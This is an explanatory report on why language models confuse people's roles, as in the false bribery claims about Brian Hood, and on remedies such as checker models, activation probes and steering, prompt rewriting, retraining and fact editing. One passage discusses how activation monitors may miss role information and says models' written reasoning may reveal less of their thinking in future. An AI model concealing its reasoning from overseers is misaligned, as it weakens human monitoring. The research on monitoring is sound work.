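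A user's doubt can serve as a warning. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often Gemini-3-Flash repaired errors planted in answers, including swapped people, places and other entities. The model repaired 75.0% of these swaps without feedback and 84.4% when a user pointed to the problem without giving the solution, as in "Are you sure about X?" Swaps were the hardest of the four error types to repair in both conditions. The hint is more specific than the usual warning to a witness because it shows where the error is. Every answer in this comparison contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often the same hint would make the model abandon a correct answer.

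### A second model as checker

A developer can also have a second model compare the answer with the text. According to *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), models detect wrong entities more easily than wrong relations. When checking answers to questions, leading models were right about 70–85% of the time on relation errors, and strong open models about 60–75%. The models did worse on dialogue summaries. A role reversal is a relation error, so these figures are a better guide to how well a checker will catch one than its overall accuracy.

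A checklist can direct the second model to check the roles. The checklist for conversation summaries in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes questions on whether the summary attributes every statement, decision and task to the right participant, and whether it reverses a decision or outcome. *InFi-Check* (2026) distinguishes errors about people from errors about actions and pronouns. In one of its examples, "Gonzales was also indicted" becomes "She was also indicted", which could transfer the charge to another woman in the text. *LongNovel* (2026) is a harder test that uses summaries of passages from novels up to about 100,000 tokens long. Its eight types of error include false relations and reversed logic.

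However, the checker may share the first model's expectations. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), models had to grade answers against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a false one. One false reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A model marked the matching answer wrong because it relied on its own knowledge that the enemy is Shere Khan. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of six judge models fell by 40 to 48 percentage points in the worse of two conditions.

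Ignoring an absurd reference may be sensible in everyday use, but it is dangerous when the text is right and the model's belief is wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models may judge a statement by whether it occurs in their training data instead of whether the given text supports it. If two models expect a man in a bribery story to be the briber, their agreement is weak evidence that Hood was one.

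### Errors that checking cannot reach

These checks work best when the context contains a passage that states the role. ChatGPT very probably had no such passage when it wrote about Hood in early 2023. Asking ChatGPT for its source might only have led it to invent an article to support the false accusation.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead models to produce errors even if the training data contained none. In one example, three popular models gave the wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation. If a model never learned the title, checking will not retrieve it.

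Sometimes, though, the weights contain a fact that the first answer missed. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a set of Arabic AI models, describes training a model to answer a question, test itself with a related one, revise its answer if necessary, and judge whether its answers are consistent before either answering or declining. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that this kind of training reduced wrong answers, and not only by making models decline more often. So a second question can sometimes help on the recall route as well. But that study used short factual questions, and a strong expectation about someone's role can also make wrong answers consistent.

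A consistent misreading is equally hard to catch. Qwen3-VL-8B, which got most English passives wrong, would probably misread "Peter Lang was accused by Eva Brandt" again when it checked its own answer. Quoting the source sentence still helps because a person or a better model can read it correctly.

### The cost in correct answers

A strict checker also rejects some true statements. Suppose a system produces 1,000 statements about people's roles, and 50 of them are wrong. If checkers performed as they did on Verma's court opinions, with wrong roles in place of wrong pages, the results would be roughly as follows.

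| Checker | Wrong statements caught (of 50) | Correct statements rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 332 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 30 | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 39 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 catch the same number of errors, but GPT-4o rejects nearly three times as many correct statements. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most selective of the three, rejects about two correct statements for every error it catches. Newer models may do better, but false alarms remain a problem as long as errors are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate means rejecting many correct statements.

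People have a similar problem. After a warning, they sometimes reject true details because the discredited source also mentioned them. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. Smołka and Rubínová's main analysis did not find this effect, but an additional analysis found some evidence of it in the multiple-choice test.

Researchers could test whether a source question improves a model's judgment or only makes it cautious by asking plain and source questions about the same news reports. They would remove the sentence that states the person's role from half of the reports. If the source question improves judgment, the model should make fewer role reversals on the complete reports without losing correct answers, and should decline to answer only when the sentence is missing. If the model declines equally often with or without the sentence, it has only become more cautious.

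How much caution is worthwhile depends on the statement. Nuest argues that an overcautious witness is better than an overconfident one when a defendant's guilt is at stake, and the same is true of a chatbot that is about to call somebody a criminal. If a check fails, the system could fetch the full article, or show the user the sentence and say that the person's role is uncertain, instead of refusing to answer. Refusing to connect Hood with the bribery scandal would avoid defaming him, but it would also leave out that he helped expose it.

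## Remedies predicted by the binding and recall accounts

Asking the model for a source helps only if it can still retrieve who did what. If the link between name and role has failed, a remedy has to act on that link, and the binding and recall accounts differ on where the link is.

If an article about the bribery scandal is in the context and the model fails to link Hood to his role, restoring that link should correct the answer, and so should rewriting the article to make the link easier to form. If the model instead answers from its weights, a clearer article can't correct the answer because the answer doesn't depend on it. The remedy is then to change the training data or the stored fact, or to give the model a document that states Hood's role. Correcting the stored fact won't help the model follow a story about two strangers, since that fact is only about Hood.

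### Finding the right link behind a wrong answer

A model that gives Boris the wrong role may still have the right one in its activations. *Legible Failures* measures how often this happens in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion weights. Each test listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word as its "obligation". After 64 random tokens as a distraction, one of the nouns appeared again, and the model had to supply its action word. Every test used new random pairs, so the model could not have learned the answer in training.

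The researchers trained a probe to read the right word from the residual stream at the last token of the question. They trained it on a third of the tests, used another third to choose the best layer, and measured its accuracy on the rest. On the questions that the model got wrong, choosing one of the eight listed words at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The probe exceeded that by 19.6 percentage points on average, so it identified the right word in about a third of these cases. The average excludes two of the 16 models because they made only about 4 and 11 errors in 200 questions.

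The probe recovered the right word for 65% of the errors in OPT-1.3B, but for less than 12.5% in the two weakest models. More accurate models tended to have more of these recoverable errors.

A probe might also score well by favouring, for example, the last word in the list. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about all eight nouns in turn. A probe that did this would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The actual probe's answer changed with the question, and its accuracy was 37.1 percentage points above that rate.

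Disagreement between the probe and the model's answer can signal an error. It predicted errors better than the model's confidence did, but not reliably better than a simple measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers. That measure needs no access to the activations.

### Putting the link back

A second experiment tested whether the probe's reading could correct the answer. The lists now had six pairs, followed by 256 tokens that looked like computer code. Whenever the probe disagreed with the model, the researchers steered the residual stream *h* at the end of the question:

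*h*(new) = *h* + 0.5 ‖*h*‖ *u*.

The vector *u* has length 1 and points from the average activation for the word the model gave towards the average for the word the probe read. The researchers did not use the right answer to choose this direction. When the two words were the same, they changed nothing.

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. The table gives percentages. The last column comes from a control in which the researchers steered towards the right answer instead of towards the probe's reading.

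| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected with the right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 93 | 94 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 69.3 | 65 | 79 | 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 89 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 29 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 31 | 64 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 86 | 18 |
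| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 90.7 | 38 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 94 | 100 |

Steering by the same amount in a random direction corrected only 2–18% of the errors, so the direction mattered. A better probe would have helped a lot in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where steering towards the right answer corrected 94% of the errors. It would have made little difference in DeepSeek-Coder, where such steering corrected only 18% and the chosen layer seems to have little effect on the model's answer.

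The method also spoiled right answers when the probe misread them. If *a* is the accuracy before steering, *r* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it keeps, steering helps only when

(1 − *a*) *r* > *a* (1 − *k*).

Of 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering would correct about 211 of the 680 wrong ones and spoil about 115 of the 320 right ones. This is a net gain only because the model was wrong so often. One Gemma model was right 98% of the time on ordinary questions about lists. Of 1,000 answers from a model that accurate, steering at the rates for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct would correct about 8 of the 20 wrong ones and spoil about 29 of the 980 right ones. The rates would probably change in a better model, but this kind of repair has to be very selective to be worth using on a good one.

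The steering also didn't transfer well. In a separate replication, the researchers steered at a fixed place instead of choosing the place and strength for each model. This corrected 25–59% of the errors in four Pythia models, but at most 19% in four small models from other families. Even steering towards the right answer there corrected only 13–38% of the errors in those four, so the place was wrong for them, regardless of what the probe read.

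Sometimes there may be no link to restore. When a later instruction replaced an earlier pair, the probe did little better than guessing on the questions the model got wrong. Telling the model in the prompt that later instructions replace earlier ones didn't help. A story in which the accuser later becomes the accused could cause the same difficulty.

These lists are very different from a news report because they describe no actions between people and every answer is a single word. The closest equivalent in this format is a list such as "Anna: accuser, Boris: accused". The method also needs access to the model's activations.

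A simpler repair was to write the probe's reading into the prompt just before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points in another set of six models, while inserting a wrong word lowered it by 9.6 points. The model that was already 94% accurate fell to 89%. The largest gain, DeepSeek-Coder's rise from 28% to 69%, is puzzling because in the main experiment the probe had found the right word in only 14% of the cases that model got wrong. The researchers did not keep the records of individual tests, so the reason is hard to check.

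Repetition also helped the people who watched Kersten and colleagues' clips, who accepted fewer exchanged roles in events they had seen three times. But they saw the true event again, whereas the model gets a probe's reading of it, which may be wrong.

### Repairs that did not work

*Legible Failures* cites two studies in which similar repairs failed. In the first, *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and found the direction in the activations that best separated wrong answers from right ones. They then steered the activations forwards and backwards along that direction, at three strengths, before the model produced its first word. The steering did not correct any wrong answers in any model.

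Roy and colleagues give two possible explanations. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a single intervention at one layer may be too crude. The content of the intervention may also matter. Their direction was the same for every question, so at best it could indicate that an answer was likely to be wrong, not who wrote the novel or won the match. The successful repair targeted a particular word in the context. If a model has never learned a fact, there is no such word to target, and the recall account predicts that steering will fail.

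The second study is harder to explain this way, because the information was in the prompt. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. The model missed 79 of those 144, but a probe on its activations ranked a random urgent case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time.

The most successful repair strongly pushed the model's activations towards their average for urgent cases it had caught. This corrected 19 of the 79 misses and undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. A weaker push corrected five misses and undid five correct detections. Holding 20 internal features associated with danger at fixed values changed no decisions. In a second model, designed so that people can adjust medical concepts inside it, adjusting the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses and undid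 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than adjusting random concepts.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge but fails to act on it. The probe's score may overstate this knowledge. A doctor invented 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients' records. A probe could therefore earn much of its score by telling invented cases from real ones. The word lists controlled for such shortcuts, because the same list required a different answer for each question.

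Neither study concerned roles. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. The researchers tested one Qwen and two Gemma models with 12 to 27 billion weights. At the end of the sentence, a probe identified who had acted with 97.5–98.9% accuracy. But when they trained the probe on some pairs of people and tested it on another, its accuracy at that position fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which they attribute to the test's design. At the name itself, accuracy on new pairs was 59–64%. This is a serious obstacle for a tool that repairs news reports, because it would constantly have to handle new names.

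The researchers also steered the models along a direction that made them more likely to name the doctor as the one who acted. If steering changed the doctor's role, its effect should depend on the role the doctor had in the sentence. Any such difference was no larger than when they steered along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef. Steering seems to have made the models more likely to say "doctor" regardless of the doctor's role.

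The edits may have been too weak, which makes this result less convincing evidence against repair. To check that their edits were strong enough, Dawlah and colleagues replaced the doctor with the nurse in part of the activations. That should have changed the answer's probability by at least 0.05, but the largest change was 0.0048. Feng and Steinhardt reversed answers by exchanging the tags of two names, so editing the link between two particular items may work better than a general shift towards "the one who acts".

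Dawlah and colleagues also tested their probe on the "workspace", a small part of the residual stream that other researchers had identified and whose content a tool can translate into words. The probe could hardly read roles from it, scoring 57–59%, no better than from a random part of the same size. A monitor that reads the workspace could therefore report that a model is processing "reporter", "defendant" and "abuse" without reporting which person is which. In the largest Gemma model, however, the workspace did affect roles. Removing its ten most active directions at the name cut the model's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations directly has become more urgent for Anthropic, because models' outputs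 and written reasoning may reveal less of their thinking in future.

### Simpler text

Anyone who controls the prompt can make links easier to form, even without access to the activations. Bogdan and Lindsey found that most models that confused two people who shared an object became nearly perfect when each sentence had one person and one action. For example, "Hood exposed and his colleagues paid the bribes" would become "Hood exposed the bribes. His colleagues paid the bribes." The strongest models of late 2025 mostly didn't need this change, so it should help smaller and older models most.

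Pronouns can also be rewritten. *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025) replaced pronouns with the names they referred to before a search system indexed the documents. The system then found relevant documents more reliably with every indexing method tested. This matters on the search route, where an extract may begin with "He confessed" when the man's name is in the previous paragraph. Replacing pronouns also makes the text longer.

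The person or model rewriting a sentence can also get the roles wrong, though. If a model misreads "The auditor was accused by the mayor", its simplified version will state the wrong roles in clearer wording than the original. Replacing a pronoun with the wrong noun would cause the same problem. The original sentence should therefore be kept next to the rewritten one.

Splitting sentences wouldn't have helped with Bernklau's articles, because a byline doesn't state what the reporter did. A website or search tool could add a sentence that does, such as "Martin Bernklau wrote this article. He is not the defendant." It would have to add this to every extract, since an extract from the middle of a report usually lacks the byline. No published study seems to have tested this on court reports. It would be easy to try, and no model would have to infer who wrote each article, because the website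 already has that information.

### Training models to keep track

Developers can also train a model to handle links better in any text. According to *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), further training in mathematics made models much better at tracking which item belonged where. The models used largely the same internal components as before, but these components handled information about position better.

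*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) suggests that training a model to follow instructions can improve its answers about where objects are more than its tracking of them. The study tested OLMo 2 models before and after this training on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. The training raised accuracy by up to 52.4 points when the models were asked where an object was. It brought no improvement on a second test, which checked whether a model gave the right ending of a sentence a higher probability than a wrong one, and the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. That model had apparently already tracked the objects well when it could not yet answer questions about them.

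In the same study, people answered 75% of the direct questions correctly and did worse as the number of objects and places grew. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost perfect throughout. The comparison favours the models because people had 40 seconds to read each story and then answered from memory. The stories also contain no roles that two people could swap.

Training on images may also help models with text. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text tended to bind items by position, and that further training on images shifted them towards more symbolic binding. They then did better at retrieving information from text alone, including long texts. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that position is unreliable in the middle of a long list.

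Another approach is to train a model to take items one at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) trained models to count objects or search for them in pictures. Models that learned to point to each object before answering could handle more objects than they had seen in training. The paper had predicted that models trained to answer directly would instead learn shortcuts that fail on new pictures. With a court report, the equivalent would be to list every person and their role before answering a question about one of them. If binding is the problem, this should reduce errors most when the text names many people.

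### Changing the training data

None of these remedies would have helped ChatGPT in early 2023 if its false statements about Hood came from its weights. The most direct remedy for a missing link is to train the model on the missing statement. The training data must state the fact in both orders to overcome the reversal curse, since extra wordings in the same order didn't help Berglund and colleagues' models.

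Golovneva and colleagues proposed automatically reversing the word order of each training text, keeping names intact, and training on both versions. Wang and Sun object that such methods sidestep the problem because the model still doesn't store the two directions as one fact. If they are right, anyone correcting a fact in the model has to correct it in both directions.

Reversed text would also help little if hardly any text states a reporter's job. The data would need more sentences that say what he does, and the relation between error and frequency that Zhang, Li and colleagues found gives an idea of how many. Suppose 1,000 training texts have a reporter's byline above a crime story and 10 texts call him a journalist, a ratio of 100 to 1. If bylines overshadow those statements in the way described earlier, the error rate depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Ten more statements would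 halve the ratio. The next equal reduction in errors would take 20 more, and the one after that 40. A developer could also leave the bylines out of the training text, which would weaken the reporter's association with crime but also remove the evidence of who wrote what.

### Changing the architecture

Wang and Sun's design lets a small model recall facts in both directions by predicting representations instead of words and keeping names separate in a memory layer. Widening the model instead of adding that layer helped only a little. Ordinary layers with 61.1 million weights did much worse than the memory layer with 61.4 million, so the improvement came from keeping names separate rather than from extra capacity.

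Such a model might even outperform models that are given the facts in context. On arithmetic problems that required combining up to about 6,500 facts, it did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts.

The design depends on conditions that news reports don't meet. The memory layer treats each name as a separate thing, so it would hinder learning about somebody who appears both by name and as "the mayor of Hepburn Shire". Two people with the same name would presumably share one entry. The experiments also used only relations with a single answer, such as husband and wife, whereas several people may have paid bribes in the same scandal. Nobody has tested whether the design makes a model less likely to confuse a whistleblower with a briber.

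### Editing one fact

Changing the weights for a single fact is much cheaper than retraining. Meng and colleagues' method, in simplified form, treats a layer as a matrix *W* that turns a name's key *k* into a vector of facts. To make it produce *v* instead, the edit adds

Δ*W* = (*v* − *W* *k*) *k*ᵀ / ‖*k*‖².

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. But the edit also changes the output for every other name whose key overlaps with *k*. For a key *q* of the same length, the change is

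Δ*W* *q* = cos(*k*, *q*) (*v* − *W* *k*).

Names with similar keys therefore interfere with each other here, as they do in ordinary training. The actual method reduces this interference for typical keys but can't remove it for every name. The risk is greatest for people with nearly identical names. Correcting Jeffery Battle's record, for example, could alter Jeffrey Battle's.

An edit can also change too little. Wang and Sun cite earlier work in which models didn't apply an edited fact in the reverse direction. After an edit to what follows "Brian Hood", a model might still complete "The bribes were paid by" with his name. It may also still repeat related claims, such as the invented prison sentence. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to update facts that followed from the edited one, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

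### Supplying a document or blocking the name

That result supports the remaining prediction of the recall account, that a model needn't remember a role if a document in its context states it. Copilot described Bernklau correctly once it had retrieved a report about the false accusations. But the model still has to read the document correctly and bind each role to the right person. Extracts from several trials could therefore introduce new errors, which one short page stating Hood's role outright should avoid. The first section of a person's own website might be enough, if the search tool finds it.

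Blocking a name works whichever explanation is right, because it stops the answer without correcting anything. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood and David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer, a name many people share, by mistake.

A filter on the name "Brian Hood" does not distinguish the whistleblower from anyone else with that name. It can also fail to protect him, because an answer that says the mayor of Hepburn Shire paid the bribes identifies Hood without naming him.
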